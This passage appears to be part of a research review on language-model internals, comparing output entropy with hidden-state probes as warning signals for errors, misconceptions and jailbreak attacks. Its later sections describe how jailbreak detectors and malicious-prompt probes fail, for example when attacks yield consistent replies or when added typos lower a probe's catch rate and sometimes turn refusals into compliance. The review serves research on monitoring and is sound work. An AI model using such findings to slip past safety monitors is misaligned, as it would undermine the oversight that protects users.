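The scrambled message contained the same words as the first-person reassurance but produced readings close to those for technical messages, so vocabulary alone cannot explain the shift. The probes may still have detected the meaning of the message rather than a state that guides the model's actions. They were also trained on stories, which are very different from a log of failed commands.

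Another possible explanation is that the model responded more readily to direct permission. The first-person message included "You can stop if you want", whereas the impersonal one described stopping as an available option. Each condition used only one wording, and the rates of 36% and 14% represent only 18 and 7 tasks. Giving up on a tool that never works is arguably the better choice, so a higher rate of abandonment is not necessarily a failure.

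### Is readable information used?

The main objection to all these findings is that a probe can detect information in hidden states that the model does not use. If a detected sign of uncertainty has no effect on the next token, it is misleading to say that the model "knew" it should not answer.

Shuffled labels and classifiers given only the prompt help check that a probe detects the intended property. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, added a check for superficial cues. They built pairs of harmful and safe statements that differed only by the word "not", then replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". They tested 16 models, and probe scores fell in those whose hidden states had separated the original pairs well. A probe that responded only to the presence of an extra word would have worked with either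 "not" or "ttt".

These controls cannot show that the model uses the property. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) provides some evidence that models can use such a property, in this case confidence. Models first answered questions without an option to abstain, and their measured confidence predicted which questions they declined once they had that option. But a question's difficulty could affect both the confidence measure and the decision to abstain, so this correlation needs support from an intervention.

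Interventions differ in how well they answer the objection. Ruscio and Thompson's repair added a new route from a classifier to the output, so it would work even if the model had never used the information. Halawi and colleagues only removed attention heads, so the better answers must have come from computation that GPT-J was already doing. Their false-example result is therefore the more convincing evidence that information survives, although it comes from an older model.

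An intervention also needs a random comparison, because any large enough disturbance will change the output. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, removing the parts that favoured answering lowered the AUROC of $\Delta$ by 0.17, while removing the same number of random parts lowered it by 0.07. In Ruscio and Thompson's experiment, random pushes had nearly as much effect as the targeted ones. Pushing hidden states along the uncertainty direction in Llama's middle layers changed the most likely token 79% of the time, and a random push of equal size did so 74% of the time. In Qwen, the figures were 27% and 26%.

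Ruscio and Thompson later replaced this version of their work with a narrower study of factual questions, which tests the objection more directly. They checked whether eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters had the first token of the right answer readable in their middle and late layers when they answered wrong. They counted a token as readable if it scored higher than a set of decoys.

Three methods for reading internal representations each found the right token in 23% to 43% of failures, but all three found it together in only 10% to 16%. Some of these hits were luck. In Llama-3.1-8B, a trained probe found the right token in 30% of failures, and a probe trained on random labels found it in about 13%.

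The study then raised the right token's score to a level typical of the model's correct answers. This made the token the top choice in most failures for most models, but the full answer usually remained wrong. The study also copied internal activity from a wording of the question that the model answered correctly to one that it answered incorrectly. Copying from the middle layers and from late feed-forward blocks could restore the right first token, which suggests that the model had not boosted that token enough before the output when given the failing prompt.

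Failures where the right answer could be read from a hidden state were no easier to repair than other failures. They should have been easier if a small change were enough to bring a readable answer to the output. For single facts, at least, being able to read the answer is therefore little evidence of how close the model was to giving it.

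## What inside the model narrows its outputs?

Researchers have looked for what narrows a model's outputs by switching off or changing attention heads, single neurons, directions in hidden states, and the stored vectors that attention uses.

### Words in the prompt become more likely

A language model gives extra probability to tokens that have already appeared in its prompt, even irrelevant ones. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, call this contextual entrainment. They had GPT-2 XL and four Llama models complete sentences such as "Greece is located on the continent of", with one of four kinds of text in front:

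- a true statement of the same kind ("Japan is in Asia")
- a true statement about something else ("Bananas are yellow")
- a single random word ("Promotion")
- a false statement of the same kind ("Japan is in Africa")

In each case, the word from the added text ("Asia", "yellow", "Promotion" or "Africa") became more likely as the next token. These words usually started with a probability between 0.001% and 0.1%, and the added text could multiply it by 10 to 100. "Promotion" has nothing to do with Greece, so part of the effect does not depend on meaning. But meaning has some influence, because false statements had a larger effect than true ones.

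To locate the effect, Niu and colleagues trained an on-off switch for each of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 attention heads. The training favored settings that put the right answer furthest ahead of the distracting word, with a penalty for every head switched off. It switched off 36 heads for questions about capital cities. Across 15 kinds of question, it switched off between 3% and 11% of the heads, and the set varied by kind. The table shows the results for capital cities.

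| Condition | Right answer's lead over the distracting word (logits) | Distracting word's average rank |
|---|---|---|
| No added text | 10.76 | 1,757 |
| Added text | 7.69 | 38 |
| Added text, 36 heads off | 13.20 | 1,290 |

Switching off the heads reversed most of the distracting word's rise in rank. It also gave the right answer a bigger lead than it had without any added text, probably because the procedure rewarded the widest possible lead rather than a return to normal. Other abilities, such as arithmetic and translation, declined only slightly.

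Entrainment did not narrow the output in this test. A lead of 7.69 makes the right answer about 2,200 times as likely as the distracting word, and the right answer ranked first with or without the added text. In one example with a stronger effect, the prompt falsely named Moscow as Germany's capital and then asked for Nigeria's. The right answer led "Berlin" by only 0.86 and "Moscow" by 2.00. With the heads off, these leads grew to 7.54 and 7.79. Entropy over these three tokens was 0.85 nats with the heads on and 0.01 with them off, so the heads made the output more varied.

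### When a stronger pull narrows the output

Entrainment can narrow the output if it raises a wrong answer's score far above the right answer's. In *Better and Worse with Scale*, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) measured its strength in seven Cerebras-GPT models, using false statements that contradicted the right answer, such as "The capital of Germany is Munich." These statements raised the wrong answer's score by 9.69 in the smallest model (111 million parameters) and by 2.30 in the largest (13 billion).

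Suppose that the right answer starts with a lead of 2 over a single wrong answer, and its own score does not change:

| Boost to the wrong answer | Right answer | Wrong answer | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 12% | 0.37 |
| 2.30 | 43% | 57% | 0.68 |
| 9.69 | 0.05% | 99.95% | 0.004 |

The smaller boost nearly doubles entropy and the larger one reduces it almost to zero, so entrainment could be one reason false statements narrow some outputs and broaden others. Kukreja and colleagues did not report entropy.

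Larger models were worse at ignoring random words, whose boost rose from 0.82 in the smallest model to 1.97 in the largest. The trend for false statements may depend on the measure. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (Liu and Chu, 2026) measured how much a sentence in the prompt raises its own probability as a reply, and found that this effect grew slightly with model size for false statements.

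### Switching off entrainment heads

A direct contradiction can lower a model's accuracy much more than an irrelevant statement can. When Liu and Chu put a sentence like "Tokyo is part of France" before a question about which country Tokyo is in, the accuracy of the base version of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 79.4% to 22.4%. The instruction-tuned version fell from 79.2% to 55.3%.

Liu and Chu then searched for entrainment heads in six models, using 16 kinds of question. For each model, they tested a separate set of heads for each kind of question, and a shared set of the heads that appeared in at least half of the separate sets. The shared sets contained 2% to 4% of each model's heads. They measured entrainment as the average rise in log-probability per token, so a value of 2.02 means tokens became about 7.5 times as likely on average.

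| Heads switched off | Entrainment | Accuracy, no added text | Accuracy, true statement about another subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.02 | 77.5% | 60.7% |
| Random heads | 2.01 | 73.4% | 58.8% |
| Shared set | 1.11 | 75.2% | 64.5% |
| Separate set for each kind of question | 0.05 | 70.7% | 62.1% |

The comparison with random heads makes this good evidence that the chosen heads cause entrainment. However, entrainment explains only part of the lost accuracy. In the base version of Gemma-2-9B, an irrelevant true statement cut accuracy from 61.5% to 7.8%. Switching off the separate sets removed about three quarters of the entrainment, but accuracy recovered only to 9.5%.

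Liu and Chu chose the heads using true statements about other subjects, and the accuracy test in the table also used such statements. It is therefore unclear whether switching off these heads would help with false statements that contradict the answer, which had harmed Llama the most.

### Heads that weigh the prompt against learned facts

Earlier research divided some attention heads into "context heads", which promote the answer in the prompt, and "memory heads", which promote the answer learned in training. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) found that a head's role can depend on the prompt. They gave Gemma-2b either one false sentence about a country's capital or a coherent paragraph of false evidence. The table shows how the probability of the false answer changed when they switched off each of four influential heads.

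| Head | One false sentence | False paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 |

When the context was a single false sentence, all four attention heads suppressed the false answer, but when it was a paragraph, two of them promoted it. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) notes that changing one head may therefore not steer a model reliably.

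Switching off more attention heads did not always make the learned answer more likely. Li and colleagues ranked heads by how much switching off each one favoured the learned answer. With the false paragraph in the prompt, the learned answer had a probability of 0.03. This rose to 0.12 with the top head off and 0.24 with the top three off, but was only 0.14 with the top ten off. This is probably because switching off a head changes the input to later layers, where other heads may then behave differently.

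The solution runs the model twice. The first run saves the outputs of a few attention heads whose effects were consistent across several kinds of prompt, and the second adds scaled copies of them back in. This almost completely reversed the model's tendency to follow the false paragraph.

Li and colleagues measured probabilities and accuracy, not entropy. If the learned and false answers shared all the probability, entropy would be 0.13 nats with every head on and 0.55 nats with the top three off. Partly restoring the learned answer can therefore make the output more varied, but fully restoring it would narrow the output again around the right answer.

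*To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) reports that Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to choose between the prompt and prior knowledge, and found a single direction in one layer that can be used to adjust how much the model relies on the prompt. For conflicts between facts that a model learned in training, *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) reports that changing selected heads worked better than changing whole layers.

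### Neurons that regulate confidence

Some neurons change the entropy of the output with little effect on which token ranks first. A neuron here is one number inside a feed-forward block, and it adds a fixed vector to the hidden state in proportion to its activity. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, explain how these "entropy neurons" work:

1. The neuron adds length to the last hidden state in directions that hardly affect the token scores.
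2. The model rescales the whole state to a roughly standard length, which shrinks everything else in it.
3. The token scores move closer together, as they would at a higher temperature.

Suppose a hidden state is (2, 1, 0, 2), where the first three numbers are token scores and the fourth does not affect the output. Its length is 3. If a neuron raises the fourth number to about 5.57, the length doubles to 6. Rescaling the state to its original length halves every number, so the scores become 1, 0.5 and 0. The entropy of the token probabilities rises from 0.83 to 1.02 nats, and the ranking of the tokens stays the same.

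Stolfo and colleagues tested this by setting neurons to their average activity, first with normal rescaling and then with the scale held fixed. Holding the scale fixed removed a substantial part of the effect for six entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, but made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) found the same neurons in GPT-2 models without the rescaling step, where this route to the output no longer exists.

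Entropy neurons can counteract narrowing. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small passages of 100 tokens, each followed by an exact copy. Entropy dropped during the copy because the next token was easy to predict. When they stopped one entropy neuron from rising above its average activity in the original passage, entropy dropped by up to a further 70%, which shows that the neuron had been limiting the drop. The neuron's activity depended on induction heads, which find an earlier copy of a sequence and predict the token that came next. Disabling three of these heads brought its activity during the copy close to the level in the original passage.

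A false statement followed by a matching question also encourages models to copy. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) used prompts such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". They classed each answer as coming from the prompt (Italy), from memory (France) or from neither, then set the entropy neurons in the last layer to their average activity. The table shows the share of answers that changed, with the average for random sets of neurons of the same size in brackets.

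| Model | All answers that changed class | From neither to the prompt's answer | From memory to the prompt's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.3% | 3.3% (0.4%) | 0.0% (1.2%) |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.1% | 2.0% (0.7%) | 0.0% (0.3%) |
| Phi-1.5 | 1.0% | 2.5% (0.3%) | 0.4% (0.2%) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.5% | 0.0% (0.3%) | 2.2% (0.6%) |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.5% | 6.2% (0.2%) | 0.5% (0.9%) |

In four models, intervening on entropy neurons changed some answers that had matched neither the prompt nor the model's memory to the prompt's answer. But in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-3, it switched fewer answers from memory to the prompt than random interventions did. These results support only a weaker claim than Tighidet and colleagues' conclusion that entropy neurons suppress copying from the prompt in favour of memory.

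The size of the effect also depends on what replaces the neurons' normal activity. In Llama-3-8B, setting the neurons to unusually high values changed the class of 99.5% of answers, compared with 0.5% when they were set to their average values. Such high values may disrupt the model rather than reveal what the neurons normally do.

Fixing the activity of entropy neurons is likely to have only small effects under greedy decoding, because these neurons mainly change how far apart the token scores are, not which is highest. A better test would compare token entropy at the answer when the neurons work normally and when their activity is fixed. Tighidet and colleagues did not report this comparison.

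### Early commitment and surprise

Post-trained models tend to settle on the same few topics when a request leaves the choice open. *From Simulation to Enaction* tested Llama-3.1-70B on eight open requests, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and sampled 50 replies to each. The instruction-tuned model covered fewer topics than the base model on all eight, and its most common topic made up a larger share of its replies.

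The paper argues that the model commits to a topic before it writes the first token. To test this, the researchers started the model's reply with the same text (a prefill), such as "Haggis is", after either the open request or a specific one, such as "Describe haggis". In all eight cases, the instruction-tuned model's later tokens had higher entropy after the open request, where the prefill probably conflicted with the topic the model would have chosen. The base model showed the opposite pattern.

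This fits early commitment, but the two conditions differ in what the user asked for. A stricter test would use the open request in both conditions and compare a prefill on the topic the model produces most often with one on a topic it rarely produces. The conflict is also milder than in contradictory context, because haggis is a good answer to a request for a food.

The proposed explanation is surprise, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token it has just read. The researchers added tokens of different probabilities to fixed pieces of text and measured entropy before ($H$) and after ($H'$). With $S$ as the surprise of the added token, the results roughly followed

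$$\frac{H'-H}{H} \approx a\,\frac{S-H}{H} + \beta$$

A token is as surprising as expected when $S$ equals $H$. Relative to this point, more surprising tokens raised entropy and less surprising ones lowered it. In ordinary web text, $\beta$ was near zero. With chat formatting it was strongly negative, so entropy fell even after a token as surprising as expected.

The researchers then tested whether internal representations cause these changes. They averaged hidden states at different levels of surprise and pushed new hidden states towards each average. Pushing towards high surprise raised output entropy, and pushing towards low surprise lowered it. When they did the same with the model's representation of its own entropy, using averages that ranged from 0 to 0.93 nats, output entropy moved by only 0.04 nats in chats and 0.06 nats in web text.

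Steering along surprise covered layers 0 to 39, while steering along entropy covered only layers 4 to 20 but was applied more strongly, so some of the difference in their effects could come from these settings. Still, the opposite effects of high and low surprise are hard to explain as a general disturbance.

Predictable text could also create a feedback loop by lowering entropy, which makes the next token more predictable. At low temperatures, entropy fell steadily as the base model wrote. The instruction-tuned model was also more certain when continuing its own text than when continuing another model's, so studies of hostile conversations should include equal amounts of the model's own writing in the hostile conversation and its control.

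### Repetition that builds up during generation

In the constant-entropy experiment in *Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation*, the model produced loops at low entropy. With token entropy fixed at 2.0 nats, exact loops were less common, but the correlation dimension still fell, and the text repeated sentence templates or returned to the same ideas. The paper describes this as a narrowing of the model's internal path, but it calculates the dimension from next-token log-probabilities, so the dimension measures the model's outputs rather than its internal states.

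Its evidence about internal structure comes from the value cache. For each token, attention stores a "key", which helps determine how much weight the token receives, and a "value", which is the content it passes on. The researchers measured how persistent the values were along a direction $u$:

$$\lambda(u) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(u \cdot v_t)(u \cdot v_{t+1})]}{\mathbb{E}[(u \cdot v_t)^2]}$$

Here $v_t$ is the value vector for token $t$ after subtracting the average. $\lambda$ is close to 1 when the values along $u$ change slowly, and close to −1 when they change sign at every token. In one run, the highest $\lambda$ in some layers rose towards 1 around the start of the collapse while the second highest fell towards 0, which means a single slowly changing direction had come to dominate.

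The researchers then damped directions whose persistence $\lambda$ was above 0.8, reducing it to just below that level. They tested this on Qwen3-4B-Base as it continued an encyclopedia article about the philosopher Martin Heidegger. A continuation counted as collapsed if its correlation dimension fell to 8 or below.

| Setting | Not collapsed, normal generation | Not collapsed, with damping |
|---|---|---|
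| Temperature 0.7, 1,000 tokens | 8% | 56% |
| Token entropy fixed at 1.0 nats, 1,000 tokens | 5% | 33% |
| Temperature 1.0, 4,000 tokens | 6% | 99% |

Damping random directions by the same amount worked less well, so the persistent directions appear to contribute to the collapse. Damping the persistent directions also kept the dimension higher in two instruction-tuned models and for most of 60 other articles. But text that avoids collapse can still add little new information. GPT-5-mini rated uncollapsed 1,000-token continuations on how much new information they added, giving them about 2.5 out of 10 without damping and 2.2 with it.

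The prompts were neither hostile nor contradictory, so this collapse comes from generation itself. It cannot explain why Llama-3-8B kept answering "I" in Cacioli's experiment, because each answer there was a single letter and the model had no earlier text of its own to repeat.

### Which causal links have been tested under hostile or contradictory prompts?

Few intervention studies have measured entropy or repetition under contradictory prompts. Those that used such prompts mostly measured which answer the model gave, while those that measured entropy or repetition used ordinary text.

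| Intervention | Prompt | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Entrainment heads off (Niu and colleagues) | Statements about another subject, some of them false | Token scores and ranks |
| Entrainment heads off (Liu and Chu) | True statements about another subject | Sentence probability and accuracy |
| Heads switched off or scaled (Li and colleagues) | False sentences and paragraphs | Answer probability and accuracy |
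| Entropy neurons fixed (Tighidet and colleagues) | False sentences | Source of the answer |
| Entropy neurons fixed or limited (Stolfo and colleagues) | Ordinary and repeated text | Token entropy and prediction error |
| Steering along surprise (*From Simulation to Enaction*) | Chats and web text | Token entropy |
| Value-cache damping (*Escaping Mode Collapse*) | Encyclopedia articles | Correlation dimension and text quality |

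The best-supported causal link under contradictory context is that attention heads help determine whether the model gives the prompt's answer or the learned one. Halawi and colleagues found evidence that also supports this when they removed late heads from models given false examples. The evidence for entropy neurons under contradiction is much weaker, and the experiments on surprise and the value cache did not test contradictory context.

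Instructions to answer badly have received even less attention. Tan and colleagues restored accuracy in models given such instructions by editing their hidden states, but this does not show how the variety of answers changed. A direct test would repeat Cacioli's two-step instruction while switching off selected attention heads or holding entropy neurons at fixed values, then measure how much the answer letters vary across questions. If this restored the variety and the same changes to an equal number of random heads or neurons did not, the selected heads or neurons would be a likely cause of the collapse.

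## Which gives better warning, output entropy or internal readings?

A warning signal only has to differ reliably between good and bad outputs, and need not cause or explain the errors. Internal readings give much better warning than output entropy when a model is confidently wrong, but they usually need labelled examples and often fail on unfamiliar data.

### Confident misconceptions

*The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared probes with several output measures on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. With five samples per prompt, semantic entropy (the entropy of sampled answers grouped by meaning) separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.58, while probes reached 0.77 to 0.92.

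An AUC (also called AUROC) of 0.58 means that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher semantic entropy than a randomly chosen right one 58% of the time, barely better than chance.

The table gives AUCs for four models. The self-rating is the probability a model assigns to "Yes" when asked whether its answer is correct.

| Model | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Self-rating | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
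| GPT-2 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.94 |

Entropy does badly on this test because the models repeat misconceptions almost as consistently as facts. Semantic entropy averaged 0.060 for right answers and 0.115 for wrong ones. For comparison, discrete semantic entropy is 0.50 nats when one answer out of five differs in meaning from the rest. Entropy measures whether a model's answers agree with one another, so it can be low when the model has learned a popular mistake and repeats it every time.

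On three more ordinary tests, Qwen2-7B's self-ratings had AUCs of 0.93 to 0.95, about the same as those of a simple classifier that read its hidden states (0.91 to 0.97). So the outputs contained most of the useful information on these questions, though self-rating is a different measure from entropy.

The TruthfulQA comparison also favours the probes, because Cho and colleagues trained them on labelled answers from the same test, whereas semantic entropy needs no labels. The probes judged answers supplied with the test, not answers the model wrote. When Cho and colleagues trained probes only on TruthfulQA and applied them to the three other tests, average AUCs ranged from 0.39 to 0.66. Training on several datasets raised the averages to between 0.73 and 0.91 in instruction-tuned models.

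### How many alarms would be false?

The share of false alarms depends on how common errors are, which AUC ignores. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and each detector is set to flag 10% of the right answers. If the scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, the results are:

| Detector | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | False alarms |
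|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy (AUC 0.58) | 16 | 90 | 85% |
| Weaker probe (AUC 0.77) | 41 | 90 | 69% |
| Stronger probe (AUC 0.92) | 76 | 90 | 54% |

If 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, flagging answers at random would make 90% of alarms false, and semantic entropy does only slightly better. More than half of the stronger probe's alarms are also false, and that share would rise to 93% if only 10 of the 1,000 answers were wrong.

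Entropy is more useful when a model has no answer to give. Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, asked four models 100 questions with known answers and 100 without, such as questions about people who do not exist. Token entropy detected fabrications with an AUC of 0.757. Checking the 30% of replies most suspicious by entropy, and replacing any fabrications with an abstention, raised accuracy from 75.8% to 90.2%. Choosing replies to check by length instead gave 87.6%, and choosing at random would give about 83%.

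### Distance from memorised facts

A different internal reading measures how far a hidden state is from those of facts that the model has memorised. Liang, Miikkulainen and Fiete (2026), in *Attractor Geometry of Transformer Memory*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B to memorise five-digit codes for 1,600 invented entities. For each entity, they averaged the last-layer hidden states from several wordings of the question and treated the result, $m_i$, as the centre of a memorised region. The warning signal for a new hidden state $h$ is its distance to the nearest centre:

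$$\delta = \min_i \|h - m_i\|$$

A large distance suggests that the model has no memorised answer. Liang and colleagues also tested the model without fine-tuning, on ordinary facts and on TruthfulQA. The table gives the AUCs.

| Questions | Distance | Token entropy | Ordinary probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codes for memorised and unseen entities | 0.993 | 0.968 | – |
| 196 facts about capitals, languages and continents | 1.000 | 0.622 | 0.809 |
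| TruthfulQA | 0.858 | 0.656 | 0.689 |

About 13% of the fabricated codes had near-zero entropy. An entropy threshold low enough to catch every fabrication would therefore reject 99.5% of the correct codes, while a distance threshold would reject none of them.

The way the centres were built makes the perfect score on ordinary facts less impressive. Liang and colleagues built them from the 149 questions, out of 196, that the model answered correctly. Each of those questions therefore had a centre made from its own hidden states, and the other 47 did not. Distance to centres built from 149 randomly chosen questions would probably separate those questions from the rest as well. Centres built from questions about capitals did not work on other questions, with AUCs of 0.171 on languages and 0.476 on TruthfulQA.

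The ordinary probe gives a fairer estimate of what the hidden states add. It clearly beat entropy on the 196 facts but only narrowly on TruthfulQA. It also did much worse on TruthfulQA than Cho and colleagues' probes, probably in part because it had to predict whether the model's own answer would be right, while theirs read a finished answer. The model also got only 59 of the 817 TruthfulQA questions right, so the probe had few correct examples to learn from.

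Errors that models made with high confidence provide stronger evidence for internal readings. On 2,000 trivia questions, the share of wrong answers with entropy below 0.1 was 0.3% in a model with 0.5 billion parameters and 7.8% in one with 7 billion. For these confident errors, entropy had an AUC of 0.54, while a probe reached 0.75 even though its training examples included no confident errors.

Both signals did poorly when the prompt contradicted a memorised code. The model's agreement with the memorised code fell from about 77% at the first digit to near chance by the fifth, while entropy stayed flat. Distance was not a reliable warning either (AUC below 0.75), because the model's internal state was usually close to the right memory even when its answer was wrong. The nearest centre belonged to the correct entity in 96% of cases.

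### Why low entropy is ambiguous

Suppose someone asks three models for the capital of Australia ten times each. One always outputs Canberra, one always outputs Sydney and one always refuses. Each model's responses have a semantic entropy of zero, as do those of a model that complies with a harmful request in the same way every time.

Entropy can even give a misleading warning. Mason and Anand found that invented citations had lower entropy than real ones, probably because writing a plausible reference is easier than reproducing the particular details of a real one. An alarm for high entropy would therefore tend to flag real citations before invented ones.

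The same problem affects attempts to detect attacks. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) describes a project based on the idea that attacks should make answers inconsistent, because they set safety training against the user's instructions. Semantic entropy did not detect attacks well, and the project turned to studying why. The main suspected cause was that models often respond to attacks consistently, which keeps entropy low.

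JailGuard detects jailbreaks by comparing a model's replies to altered versions of the same input. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) found that JailGuard missed attacks that succeeded every time and raised false alarms when a harmless but ambiguous input produced varied replies.

Low entropy across many questions is also hard to interpret. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked Qwen3-0.6B whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, but the model answered "YES" every time, so its answer entropy was zero even without a hostile prompt.

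A probe could still separate valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96. Most of this information was also in the output scores, since the gap between the scores for "YES" and "NO" had an AUC of 0.89. The model favoured "YES" less strongly for invalid conclusions, but it never answered "NO". Moving the decision threshold raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In an 8-billion-parameter version, the probe's AUC was only 0.008 higher than that of the score gap.

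Token entropy could have given a warning here, but answer entropy could not. The entropy over the two words is 0.19 nats when the score for "YES" leads by 3, and 0.58 when it leads by 1. Since "YES" always led, ranking the conclusions by this entropy would be equivalent to ranking them by the score gap. Cacioli's difficulty check uses only final answers, so it would miss this kind of information. Comparing the scores of the option letters could show whether Llama-3-8B's run of I's hid similar differences in score.

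### Small losses of diversity and harmful outputs

Some systems generate several candidate answers and then select one. *Less Diverse, Less Safe* (Nahin, Askari and colleagues, 2026) found that these systems produced harmful outputs more often when the candidates were less diverse. The correlation between entropy and the rate of harmful outputs ranged from −0.61 to −0.84 across four models. In successful attacks, entropy fell by an average of only 2% to 5%, depending on the model.

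Such small falls in entropy are much smaller than behavioural entropy collapse and would give poor warning of an attack. Harmless changes to a prompt can lower entropy far more. Tanner's neutral filler lowered the entropy of Claude's openings by 54% on one question. A monitor would also need to know what the entropy would have been without the attack. The correlations do not show that lower diversity caused the harm, because both changed during the same attacks.

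### Typos that break probes

Ordinary typing mistakes can make a probe miss an attack. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) found that one mistyped letter rotated the hidden state at that token by an average of 43° to 56° in three models (a cosine drift of 0.27 to 0.44). About ten tokens later, the effect had dropped below 15% of its original size.

David and colleagues then trained a probe to recognise malicious prompts from Llama-3.1-8B's hidden state at the end of the user's message. They added about three small errors to each prompt, such as a wrong letter in the last word or a full stop in place of a question mark. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the probe caught 97.4% of malicious prompts without the errors and 85.4% with them. AUC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993, although the share of malicious prompts it missed rose more than fivefold.

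Suppose 100 of 100,000 prompts are attacks. The probe would catch about 97 of them without the typos and 85 with them. It would also raise 999 false alarms in both cases, so more than 90% of its alarms would be false.

The models' replies changed less than one might expect from the probe's readings. David and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to compare the models' replies to clean and misspelled versions of 100 prompts.

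| Errors | Equivalent replies, by model and type of prompt |
|---|---|
| About three small errors | 82% to 96% |
| A typo in every second word | 50% to 76% |

Heavy typos often changed the model's replies, so a shift in the probe's reading was not necessarily a mistake. Among 294 pairs of replies to malicious prompts, the typos turned a refusal into compliance 15 times, mostly when every second word had a typo. The replies and the probe results come from different sets of prompts, so it is unclear how often the model would still have refused the attacks that the probe missed.

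Probes handle light typos better when they combine hidden states from the whole message. These probes lost at most half a percentage point with light typos, but between 4 and 17 points with heavy ones. Another solution is to add about 30 tokens of fixed text after the message and read the hidden state there, where the effect of earlier typos has faded. This cut the loss from light typos to 0.6 points.

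Unfamiliar data was a larger problem than typos. David and colleagues trained the original type of probe on all but one of their datasets and tested it on the one left out. Even without typos, the probe caught an average of only 38.9% of attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate on the seven datasets that contained both harmless and malicious prompts.

### Does combining the signals help?

Hidden states may add little to simpler signals for predicting whether an answer is correct. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested whether they improve predictions based on answer length, question difficulty and token confidence (the log-probability of the model's chosen tokens). Early in a model's reasoning, they added little when comparing answers to different questions. They still helped to separate right from wrong answers to the same question, so they may be more useful for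 choosing between candidate answers than for deciding which questions to check.

The consistency of a model's answers can also help predict where an internal intervention will work. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, asked three models 4,000 factual questions, let them answer "I don't know", and collected six answers to each. If none of the six was right, they called the error uncertain when at most two of the other five answers repeated the first, and confident when at least four did. Steering the models towards "unknown" raised the abstention rate by 18 to 44 percentage points on uncertain errors but by only 2 to 5 points on confident ones.

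An outside check can catch cases that entropy misses. Mason and Anand combined token entropy with a lookup of whether cited sources exist. Adding the lookup raised accuracy from 90.2% to 91.8% when they checked 30% of replies, but lowered it slightly, from 81.7% to 81.1%, when they checked only 10%.

Entropy can also be measured inside the model. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) tracked how entropy changed at intermediate layers, which separated attack prompts from harmless ones in three models without a trained classifier. The method performed much worse on a more difficult set of harmless prompts.
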